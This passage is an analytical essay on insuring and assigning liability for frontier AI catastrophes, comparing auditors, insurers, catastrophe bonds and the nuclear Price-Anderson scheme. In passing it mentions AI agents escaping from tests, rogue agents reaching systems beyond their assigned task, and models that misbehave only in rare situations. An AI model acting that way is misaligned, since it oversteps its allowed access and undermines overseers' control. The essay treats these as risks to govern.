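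Gregory Allen defends IVOs against Weil in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the work. Allen points out that the Connecticut and Ohio schemes license IVOs and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they verify, but these rules do little about the fee, which is Weil's main complaint. Allen's better point is that an insurer that relies on an IVO's report still has its own money at stake. Insurers could hire licensed evaluators, who would then work for a client that wants accurate findings.

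### Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil thinks UL's history supports the case for insurance instead. Fire insurers backed UL, which began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because they paid when electrical faults burned buildings down. Weil says UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to those insurers.

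Weil is right about the origins, but the later change was less clean than he suggests. UL was already charging manufacturers for tests and labels in the early twentieth century, while fire insurers still sponsored it. UL did not sell insurance, and the insurers backed it jointly, so a bad approval cost the laboratory nothing directly and cost each insurer only its share of the fire losses. The closest modern parallel is another of Weil's examples, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate vehicles. Both cases support having insurers jointly sponsor a testing laboratory, but they are weaker evidence on whether a single insurer would examine its own customer well.

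Weil's explanation is that UL stayed reliable after manufacturers began paying for it because buyers wanted an honest mark. The people a toaster might burn are mostly the people who buy it. But a company hacked by a stranger's AI agent bought nothing from the developer, and the developer's customers have little reason to pay more to protect that company.

### How an insurer prices and controls a risk

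Suppose an insurer sells the developer of the invented model a policy with a $50 million deductible and a $500 million limit. The developer pays the first $50 million of any loss, the insurer pays the next $500 million, and the developer pays the rest. In a $2 billion disaster, the developer would owe $1.5 billion, including the deductible. The deductible gives the developer a reason to avoid small accidents, and the limit protects the insurer from ruin. Exclusions remove whole categories of loss from coverage, such as losses caused by acts of war.

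The premium has to cover the average claim of $500,000 a year, plus the insurer's expenses, its profit and a margin in case the 0.1 percent figure is wrong. For frontier AI, the margin would be by far the largest part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At that rate, this policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, or 60 to 100 times the average claim.

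A premium encourages developers to take precautions only if it is lower for those that take them. If the insurer halves a $30 million premium for developers that run extra tests costing $200,000, they will all run the tests. But if the insurer cannot tell who has run them, careful and careless developers pay the same. A uniform premium might still persuade a developer to release fewer models, as Trout notes, but it does not reward the developer for making each model safer. Insurers therefore inspect their customers, and may refuse cover to those that will not adopt particular precautions.

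Trout notes that courts have sometimes held insurers liable when they took on serious safety work for a customer, which discourages insurers from doing such work. Section 324A of the *Restatement*, which lets injured strangers sue over careless safety checks, could apply to an AI insurer as well as to an evaluator.

### Why frontier AI is hard to insure

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared generative AI with nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. AI failed three and passed only one comfortably. CSIS is inconsistent about which three AI failed, but Allen's detailed discussion lists the largest possible loss, the average loss and insurers' ignorance of how customers use AI.

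Insurers know from decades of claims what a warehouse fire usually costs, but they have no such record for AI. Allen illustrates how widely AI losses vary with Air Canada's loss of 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot error and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison exaggerates the problem a little, since an insurer would price chatbot errors and copyright claims separately. But nobody has a record of claims for the kind of disaster that frontier evaluators look for.

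Many losses could also arrive at once. An insurer might have 1,000 hospital customers, each with a $10 million policy and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a total loss. Its claims would average $10 million a year. If the hospitals' losses are unrelated, more than five claims in a year would be extremely rare, so the insurer needs little more than $50 million in reserve. If all the hospitals use the same AI model and it fails at all of them at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

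Finally, the harm could exceed what insurers can pay. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover everything from hurricanes to car crashes. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much.

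Weil concedes that an insurer facing a loss of that size has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would be bankrupt either way. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also expects the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, to make catastrophes less likely. That seems right for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but it is less clear for a model that misbehaves only in rare situations.

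### The market in late 2026

Most business policies used to have no terms about AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), warns that insurers have mostly not priced this risk. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies.

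Insurers are now excluding AI from these policies. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026, and CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that have filed AI exclusions. *The Information* reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of requests for such exclusions. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed one of the broadest versions, which bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. In July the company that drafts the standard wording confirmed that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

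Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing several kinds of policy independently, so a loss may end up covered by none of them. According to CSIS, a policy that covers damage by a "user" may not cover a rogue agent if "user" means an employee or contractor. *When AI goes off-script*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests that insurers ask customers what stops their agents from reaching systems outside their assigned task. Insurers may restrict cover or charge more for customers without a good answer.

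Allen's fear that businesses will avoid AI because they cannot insure it may be premature. Regulatory approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to, and AIG, one of the largest insurers to seek approval, has said it has no current plans to use one. Liability policies still tend to cover bodily injury and physical property damage from defective AI. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because a separate market will develop as it did for cyberattacks.

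A small specialist market for AI insurance already exists. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer for errors and regulatory violations. AIUC offers up to $50 million to companies certified under its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires outside tests every quarter. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani was previously METR's chief operating officer (Fortune, 2025).

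AIUC combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy, which makes it the closest existing version of Weil's plan. But the company that judges the risk does not always bear it. Armilla, for example, sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, who provide the capital. Like an auditor paid by the developer, an agent that earns commission on each sale has some reason to be lenient, unless its contract makes it share the losses.

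Frontier developers need far more cover than specialists offer. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it provides no independent scrutiny because the developer controls it.

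Developers also shift losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. The cap does not bind people outside the contract, so a person injured by a customer's AI agent could still sue OpenAI for the full amount of the harm.

### Does insurance make firms safer?

In the example, a solvent developer without insurance would save an average of $1 million a year by running the extra tests. With the $500 million policy, the developer saves $750,000 and the insurer saves $250,000. Insurance shifts part of the incentive from the developer to the insurer without increasing the total. Abraham and another insurance scholar, Daniel Schwarcz, are sceptical of insurance as regulation largely for this reason. Inspections and deductibles mostly offset the carelessness that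 insurance itself causes, and insurers find it hard to do more than that.

Trout asks when insurers can do better than that. He works at AIUC, which would profit from compulsory insurance, though AIUC did not pay for the research. His first condition is that something else must already be making firms too careless. He finds several candidates in frontier AI:

- **Bankruptcy.** Trout thinks a $20 billion claim could ruin some start-ups but not Google, Meta or Microsoft, so he does not consider this the main problem.
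- **Competition.** Customers notice a chatbot that makes things up, so developers compete to fix that. They hardly notice a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.
- **Shared research.** A developer that pays for safety research also helps rivals that did not, so all of them do too little.
- **Shared reputation.** A disaster at one developer could turn the public against the others. Each bears only part of the damage that its own carelessness might do to the industry.
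- **Government rescue.** Developers may expect the state to pay for emergency help or to save a company it considers vital.
- **Overconfidence.** The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers tend to be more cautious.

Trout's figures for start-ups date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and noted that it was growing fast. Further growth would strengthen his view that bankruptcy matters less than the other problems, at least for claims that insurers could cover, but bankruptcy matters a great deal for larger claims.

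The argument about competition is fairly convincing, and Trout supports it with reports of developers rushing their safety tests. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey suggests that developers do too little, but not that an insurer would know what else they should do.

Even if firms take too little care, insurers may not correct the problem. Trout reviews the conditions under which insurers try to do so, and the table applies those conditions to the current market.

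| Insurers do more to prevent accidents if | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers are few, large and able to supply good information | Few and large, but insurers see little of what happens inside them |
| Policies are big, roughly above $100 million | OpenAI's reported cover qualifies; specialist policies do not |
| Liability is clear and strict, so reducing harm pays better than legal manoeuvres | No; courts are still working out what developers owe |
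| The harm does not come from criminals, who adapt to precautions | True of accidents, but not of misuse |
| Technology and law change slowly | No |
| Insurers know what could go wrong, even if they cannot tell how often | Partly; agents escaping from tests are now a known danger |
| The insurer specialises, or its customers own it | Some specialists exist, but no mutual for frontier developers |
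| One insurer covers most of the market and keeps the benefit of its research | No |

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites research finding that compulsory insurance improved environmental outcomes in oil drilling, and that insurance reduced serious pollution such as leaks from storage tanks. But insurance seems to have made some firms more careless about frequent, minor pollution. Another study linked car insurance to more traffic deaths. American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer, but safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer.

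Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because the technology changes quickly and insurers cannot easily observe their customers' internal practices. It has been profitable. In 2017 American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers worldwide about $3 billion. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021 before returning to earlier levels. Trout concludes that insurers priced the risk fairly well overall. But insurers can profit by charging high enough premiums, whether or not their customers become more secure.

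In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff published a much less favourable account. As CSIS summarises it, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow security demands and often failed to enforce them. They also reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed further attacks. According to Trout, the study found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information. An AI insurer could likewise advise a developer's staff to write down less about a model's warning signs, because that costs less than improving containment. Insurers sometimes required useful measures, such as a second login step, which an outsider can easily check.

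Abraham and Schwarcz also object that an insurer seldom keeps the benefit of making a customer safer, because a rival that spent nothing on research can then offer that customer a lower premium. They accept, though, that specialised insurers can be effective. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the opposite case in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that government regulators usually have no better information than insurers and are not paid for performance. Insurers do have better incentives to learn about risks, but the record of cyber insurance suggests that they often just charge a high enough premium instead.

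Trout therefore does not expect ordinary insurance to make frontier AI much safer. He thinks a general requirement to buy about $100 million of cover would achieve little, especially if developers could use captives. He would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and forbid captives and the usual exclusions. The sums in the invented example support his emphasis on the size of the cover.

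| Policy | Limit | Insurer's yearly saving from $200,000 of extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla's largest | $25 million | $12,500 |
| AIUC's largest | $50 million | $25,000 |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | $150,000 |
| Trout's proposed minimum | $2 billion | $1 million |

Only the last would give an insurer enough reason to pay for the tests, although an insurer could instead require them as a condition of cover and leave the developer to pay.

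Trout expects private insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million, so they would probably refuse to sell such a policy. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or the government would have to make insurers pool their money, as it did for nuclear power. Trout prefers a mutual because its members would pay for one another's accidents and so have a reason to police one another. But they would also be choosing their own auditor again. Courts deciding negligence cases look at what the industry normally does, so members might even benefit from keeping the industry's standards low. Trout recognises this danger with any insurer that dominates its market and thinks strict liability would reduce it.

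### Catastrophe bonds

Weil and a co-author, Reti, have also proposed raising money from investors outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes an AI version of the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors such as hedge funds put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors lose that amount. A disaster cannot bankrupt the payer because the money is set aside in advance.

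Investors would want a high return for such an uncertain risk. If $e$ is the share of their money they expect to lose each year and $m$ is a multiple that reflects the uncertainty, the developer pays

$$e + m \times e.$$

Reti and Weil guess that $e$ would be 2 percent and $m$ between 4 and 6, so a developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support a fund of $350–500 million, which is at most a quarter of the harm in the $2 billion example. If they shared one fund, an accident at one developer could use up the cover for all five. Reti and Weil think the market might grow to $3–5 billion within years.

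A court award is an accurate trigger for payment, but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human help, is faster but may not match the harm. The Hugging Face incident might have met such a test, although the known damage was limited. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set total, which avoids arguments about blame but makes careful developers share the cost of careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two triggers. A technical event would move the money into escrow, and a court would have to confirm liability before anyone received it. Victims could be more certain that the money existed, but they could still wait years for it.

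The proposal calls for independent auditing of the trigger rules, but it does not say who would establish that a technical event had occurred. The developer would usually hold the evidence and would have to admit a catastrophe to collect the money, while investors would lose money if they agreed that one had happened. The bond would need an outside investigator whom both sides accepted in advance, with a right to see the developer's records.

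Auditors would also affect the price. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would score each developer's safety practices, using methods drawn from evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and developers with better scores would pay less. Suppose investors saw a good score and lowered their estimate of the expected loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. With a multiple of 5, the yearly payment on a $100 million bond would fall from $12 million to $6 million. A developer would be willing to spend $200,000 on tests to get that saving, but it would be just as willing to spend the money on raising its score without improving its safety.

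Reti and Weil compare the index to credit ratings, but Weil's later essay uses credit-rating agencies as its main example of a conflict of interest. The index would have the same conflict if developers paid for their scores. Investors should choose and pay the scorers instead, because investors lose money when a score is too generous.

Selling the bonds may also be difficult. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at once. Reti and Weil suggest that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They add that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers assume. But the bonds might fail to sell only because investors didn't know how to price the risk.

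### Can auditors buy cover for themselves?

Accountants, engineers and technology consultants routinely buy professional liability insurance, which pays if a client or someone else sues them over careless work. An evaluator can apply for the same kind of policy, but there seems to be no public price or standard limit for one that clearly covers judgments about frontier models. The new exclusions could make an ordinary policy nearly useless for an evaluator. W.R. Berkley's wording would bar almost any claim against a company that only tests AI.

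Ordinary professional policies are also a poor fit for this risk. They often exclude bodily injury and property damage, the losses that courts are most willing to let third parties sue over. General liability policies cover those losses but often exclude professional services, so an evaluator could buy both and still be uninsured for a careless report that led to a physical accident. Professional policies also usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so an evaluator would have to keep buying cover for years after finishing a review.

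Price could be another obstacle. Trout says technology firms typically pay 0.3 to 3 percent of the policy limit for professional cover. At those rates, the invented evaluator's $20 million policy would cost $60,000 to $600,000 a year. If insurers charged the 6 to 10 percent that Trout expects for catastrophic AI risks, the policy would cost $1.2 million to $2 million a year, more than the $1 million fee the evaluator earns from the developer. METR would have to pay for its insurance out of donations. A large accounting or consulting firm could spread the cost over its other work, or insure itself.

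The law can change what auditors need to insure. Under the FRONTIER Act's immunity, IVOs would need little catastrophe cover, while compliance auditors would need much more.

Weil's plan offers a simpler solution because the evaluator could work for the developer's insurer. The insurer could agree not to sue the evaluator over honest mistakes and could add it to the developer's policy, which would then also pay claims against the evaluator. This would add little to the insurer's costs if claims against the developer and the evaluator shared a single limit.

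## Nuclear power: one liable party, an industry pool and a government backstop

Insuring an AI company and its auditors under one shared limit would be new, but American nuclear power has worked roughly this way since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The insurance a reactor's owner must buy also covers suppliers and contractors whom victims might blame. If that money runs out, the owners of all the other reactors contribute, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining loss. Several writers want a similar scheme for frontier AI.

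### Who pays for an American reactor accident

Until 1954 the government and the military ran every American reactor, so the government was liable for any accident. Congress then let private companies own reactors, but electricity companies largely stayed away because they could not buy affordable insurance. A 1957 act combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million of public money to address this (Faure and Vanden Borre, *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, 2008). Starting in 1975, Congress shifted the public share to the industry.

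The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, now requires each plant to carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the cover. For AI catastrophes, Trout reported likely prices of 6 to 10 percent of the cover.

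If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor. They pay nothing into this pool in advance. If a court finds that claims may exceed the total available, they also owe a 5 percent surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, puts the sum of the first $500 million, the contributions and the surcharge at about $16.3 billion.

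Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could delay payments to victims. Faure and Vanden Borre are less worried because they expect the NRC to advance the money and later collect it from the owners with interest.

The industry owes nothing above the cap. Congress has promised to consider further relief, but the act does not specify a source of funding, so victims of a very large accident would have only a weak backstop. The government has made firmer promises in other nuclear cases. For reactors under 100 megawatts, it pays for harm above the owner's insurance until the total reaches $560 million. It also covers the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion per accident.

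In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that the act needed only modest changes. Congress extended it by 40 years in 2024, so the scheme can cover reactors licensed by the end of 2065.

The largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million of cover available. They advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last case ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had come to about $71 million. No American accident has cost enough to require other reactor owners to contribute.

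The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, which leaves over $40 billion for Congress to deal with. Japan did not limit the operator's liability, but its government still had to provide money.

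### Two kinds of channelling

Channelling places all liability for an accident on one named party. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty among mostly European countries, victims of a nuclear accident do not have to prove carelessness, but they can sue only the plant's operator, because "no other person shall be liable for damage caused by a nuclear incident". In most cases the operator cannot recover the money from a supplier that was at fault. Lawyers call this strict form of channelling "legal channelling".

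American law has a looser version called economic channelling. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must waive most of its legal defences.

The stricter version also came from the United States. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context* traces it to a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum. American suppliers wanted to sell equipment in Western Europe without risking ruinous lawsuits there. The report argued that suppliers lose control of components after delivery, and that operators would choose safe suppliers anyway. India later changed its law so that suppliers could be liable for proven negligence. Its operators are state-controlled companies, and the suppliers are likely to have far more money.

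Faure and Vanden Borre doubt that legal channelling is worth having. It saves some legal costs by reducing the number of lawsuits, but it also removes suppliers' financial reason to be careful. They prefer the American version, in which suppliers can be sued but the operator's insurer pays the damages, and they think it saves similar costs. The difference in incentives looks small, though, because suppliers have little more to lose under the American version than they would if nobody could sue them.

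The amounts of money differ much more. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the current European layers as at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the country where the plant is, and €300 million from the member countries together. The European total is roughly a tenth of the American one, and taxpayers supply more than half of the European money.

### What channelling means for auditors

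Suppose an inspector carelessly approves a reactor's cooling system, and the system fails. Under the Paris Convention, victims could not sue the inspector. In the United States they could, but the operator's cover would pay. The inspector would pay nothing in either case, and neither would evaluators and IVOs under an AI law on the same model.

Nuclear safety does not depend on inspectors' fear of lawsuits. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends engineers to the plants it insures, and it pays the claims if they miss a hazard that causes an accident. The engineers give each plant a rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The NRC's inspectors don't pay for accidents, but they work for an agency that can withhold a plant's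 licence.

The FRONTIER Act copies only part of this arrangement. It would free IVOs from nearly all claims over catastrophes, but would give victims neither the no-fault liability nor the compulsory insurance that victims of a nuclear accident get in return. If Congress wants to protect IVOs, it should at least make the developers they assess strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

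A channelling law for AI would also have to specify whether the developer can recover its losses from others. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, exclusive liability usually restricts only whom victims may sue, and the named party can still claim against others. Victims could not sue an evaluator under such a law, but the developer or its insurer could still claim hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Small evaluators would need protection from these claims, through either the stricter European rule or a contract with the same effect.

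An American statute also would not protect an evaluator from foreign courts. The U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation* states that American nuclear suppliers face potentially unlimited liability for accidents that Price-Anderson does not cover. An American evaluator whose report misled people in France might likewise have to defend itself under French law, as TÜV Rheinland did.

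The Energy Department's arrangement with its contractors suggests a way to discipline inspectors without making them pay victims. The department covers a contractor's entire liability for a nuclear accident but can fine it for breaking safety rules. A non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee under the contract. A similar rule would suit an organisation such as SecureBio, which could lose what it earned from a careless evaluation but not everything it owns. The rule would have no effect on METR, which doesn't charge developers.

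### Proposals for AI

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examined. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes the rules closest to those for nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable, even without proof of carelessness, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to insure against these claims, and the law would cap what they owe.

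Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, so that the developer would owe more in practice than it does under ordinary law. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would gain little, because developers would respond by doing less rather than taking more care. The argument that a capped developer would owe more works for a start-up, but a cap below a very rich company's own wealth would reduce what that company owes.

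*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state should promise to pay for losses that nobody can insure, and should charge developers a fee based on risk for each large training run. The NRC used to charge fees for a similar promise, but it set them by multiplying a plant's power output by a fixed number, so an owner could reduce them only by building a smaller plant.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts every year, including some who work for the developers. It would pay more for answers that are more common than the other respondents predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if most others do. Developers would still want to play down the danger, so the government could ignore answers from a developer's experts when it sets that developer's fee. The method can't correct a mistake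 that all the experts share, because it can only reveal what they believe.

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Its pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, whereas the nuclear pool pays only for large accidents. Developers would therefore contribute often, but the government would probably start paying much earlier in a disaster than under the nuclear scheme.

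*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) also starts from Price-Anderson, but it considers products such as self-driving cars and risk-management tools for health care. Most accidents involving these products would be far smaller than a nuclear accident, and private insurers may learn to price the risk from experience. The case for public money is therefore weaker for them than for frontier models.

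CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers refuse to cover. It would then pay only after private insurance of roughly $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions had run out. This order makes sense because a government that sets these amounts without data will probably set them badly.

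*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other frontier developers, rather than the government, should jointly pay the rest. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails, by making the surviving insurers cover its customers' claims. The developer at fault would normally have to exhaust its own funds before the others paid, although Friedman would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse might itself be dangerous.

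Friedman would divide the bill among companies by risk, using a formula based on figures such as computing power, number of model parameters and AI revenue. These figures mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before. The formula would also need some measure of care, perhaps from an audit.

### A $30 billion loss in three layers

Suppose ten developers belong to a scheme like Price-Anderson, and a model made by one of them causes $30 billion of harm. The developer's insurer pays $0.5 billion. Each of the ten developers, including the one at fault, pays $1 billion. The state pays the remaining $19.5 billion, so the victims recover all their losses.

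What this costs taxpayers depends on the terms. Say each developer has a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing such a disaster, so the chance that one of the ten does is about 1 percent. The state's promise then costs an average of

$$0.01 \times \$19.5 \text{ billion} = \$195 \text{ million}$$

a year. If the state charges a premium to cover this, each developer pays $19.5 million a year. The state would break even over a very long period, but if the disaster came after ten years it would have collected only $1.95 billion.

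The state could also recover its money from developers afterwards. Spreading the $19.5 billion across ten developers over 20 years would require each to pay $97.5 million a year, before interest. If the state instead pursued only the developer at fault, and that company could pay another $8 billion before going bankrupt, taxpayers would bear the remaining $11.5 billion.

| Arrangement (billions of dollars) | Insurer | Ten developers | State | Victims |
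|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability, no state layer | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 19.5 |
| State pays and charges nothing | 0.5 | 10 | 19.5 | 0 |
| State has charged premiums for ten years | 0.5 | 11.95 | 17.55 | 0 |
| State recovers its payment from all ten | 0.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
| State recovers $8 billion from the developer at fault | 0.5 | 18 | 11.5 | 0 |

The terms matter even more for safety. Suppose that $5 million of extra safety work a year would halve one developer's chance of causing the disaster. It would reduce expected harm by $15 million a year, so the developer ought to do it. But most of that saving would go to other people:

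- The state would save $9.75 million.
- The nine other developers would save $4.5 million between them.
- The developer itself would save $0.5 million.
- Its insurer would save $0.25 million.

Even if the insurer passed on its share, the developer would gain only $0.75 million from work that costs $5 million. A flat state premium would not change this, since the developer would pay it whether or not it did the work. If the state halved the premium for a developer that had halved its risk, the developer would save another $9.75 million and do the work. If the state instead recovered the money from all ten developers afterwards, that would add less than $1 million to the developer's saving. So a premium based on risk is much better for safety than a bill shared equally after the event, although the shared bill is better for taxpayers.

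The scheme gives a rich developer far too little incentive to do the safety work. Under ordinary liability, a company that could pay the full $30 billion would save $15 million a year by doing that work. Capping its contribution at $1 billion, the same as its rivals', would remove nearly all of that incentive. Friedman's rule avoids this because a solvent developer pays for its own disaster. If the developer had only $8 billion, including its insurance, the other nine would owe the remaining $22 billion, or about $2.4 billion each if they split it equally.

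### How large is the subsidy?

In the example, the state charges nothing for a promise worth $195 million a year. The nuclear promise is harder to value because nobody knows the odds of a large accident. Faure and Vanden Borre cite a calculation by Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell that the subsidy had totaled $111 billion by 1988, in 1985 dollars. Two other economists replied that this figure was at least four times too high. The industry pool has since grown, so the subsidy for an accident of a given size is probably smaller today.

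*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the government has made a modest profit on Price-Anderson, but this does not disprove the subsidy. The government collected fees and no large accident happened. An insurer that charges too little also makes money until it has to pay a large claim. CSIS makes a related mistake when it suggests that an AI backstop that never pays out would cost nothing. Some developers would take less care because they would know from the start that the state would pay for the worst losses.

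A private layer of insurance beneath the state's can at least help to price the risk. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

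Insurers priced nuclear cover with little accident data, so a lack of past claims need not stop them from pricing AI catastrophes sensibly. But they knew what kind of accident they were insuring against, and they still limited how much they would pay. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers is not much larger than what insurers offered in 1957.

### Would developers police one another?

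Nuclear operators monitor one another to some extent. They jointly run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout recounts that INPO once got a power company's two top executives dismissed by showing its board and the NRC that INPO's warnings had been ignored. A mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves requires its members to belong to INPO.

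Shared liability may not be the main reason operators founded INPO. They had been liable for one another's accidents since the 1975 reform, but they founded INPO only in 1979, after Three Mile Island. The accident and the fear of stricter regulation that followed probably influenced them more than a payment no operator has ever had to make.

The example also shows why the developers and the insurer might fail to fund safety work together. If the developer did its $5 million of safety work, each rival would save $0.5 million a year, so none would pay for the work alone. All ten developers and the insurer together would save $5.25 million, just enough to cover it. They would have to agree on how to split the cost, and any of them could hold out in the hope that the others would pay.

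Developers would also have to let each other inspect their companies. AI developers have secrets that would help competitors take their customers, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest, whereas electricity companies in different parts of the country have few. Safety agreements between competitors can raise antitrust problems, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

A pool could avoid some of these difficulties by hiring its own auditors and binding them to secrecy. Like an insurer's inspectors, the auditors would work for companies that lose money if an inspection is too lenient. But the members, like those of a mutual, might prefer low standards, so a regulator would need to check the auditors' work.

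### Where the comparison is weak

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether because nuclear weapons involve centralised control and clear physical limits that AI lacks. Kierans and colleagues reply that they are comparing AI to civilian power stations, not weapons, but they accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a meltdown.

The United States has fewer than a hundred nuclear power reactors, which stay in one place and all do the same job. A serious accident releases radiation, which instruments can detect. But a frontier model might cause harm through any of the thousands of businesses that use it, and people could argue for years over whether the model, the user or a criminal was responsible. So lawmakers would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance, and CSIS wants the statute to specify the kind of model failure, the minimum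 loss and the official who certifies it.

A vague definition could lead to an expensive dispute. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers went to court over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

The same problem affects ordinary insurance. American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them. If insurers excluded AI catastrophes in the same way, neither the insurer nor the government would pay a business for an event that the insurer called a catastrophe but the government refused to certify as one.

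An AI pool would also have few members, and they might all be in financial trouble at once. People still need electricity after a reactor accident, so reactor operators can keep earning money. After an AI catastrophe, customers might abandon several developers' models, or governments might shut the models down, just when each company owed its $1 billion. To rely on those payments, the state would need security in advance, such as money in escrow.

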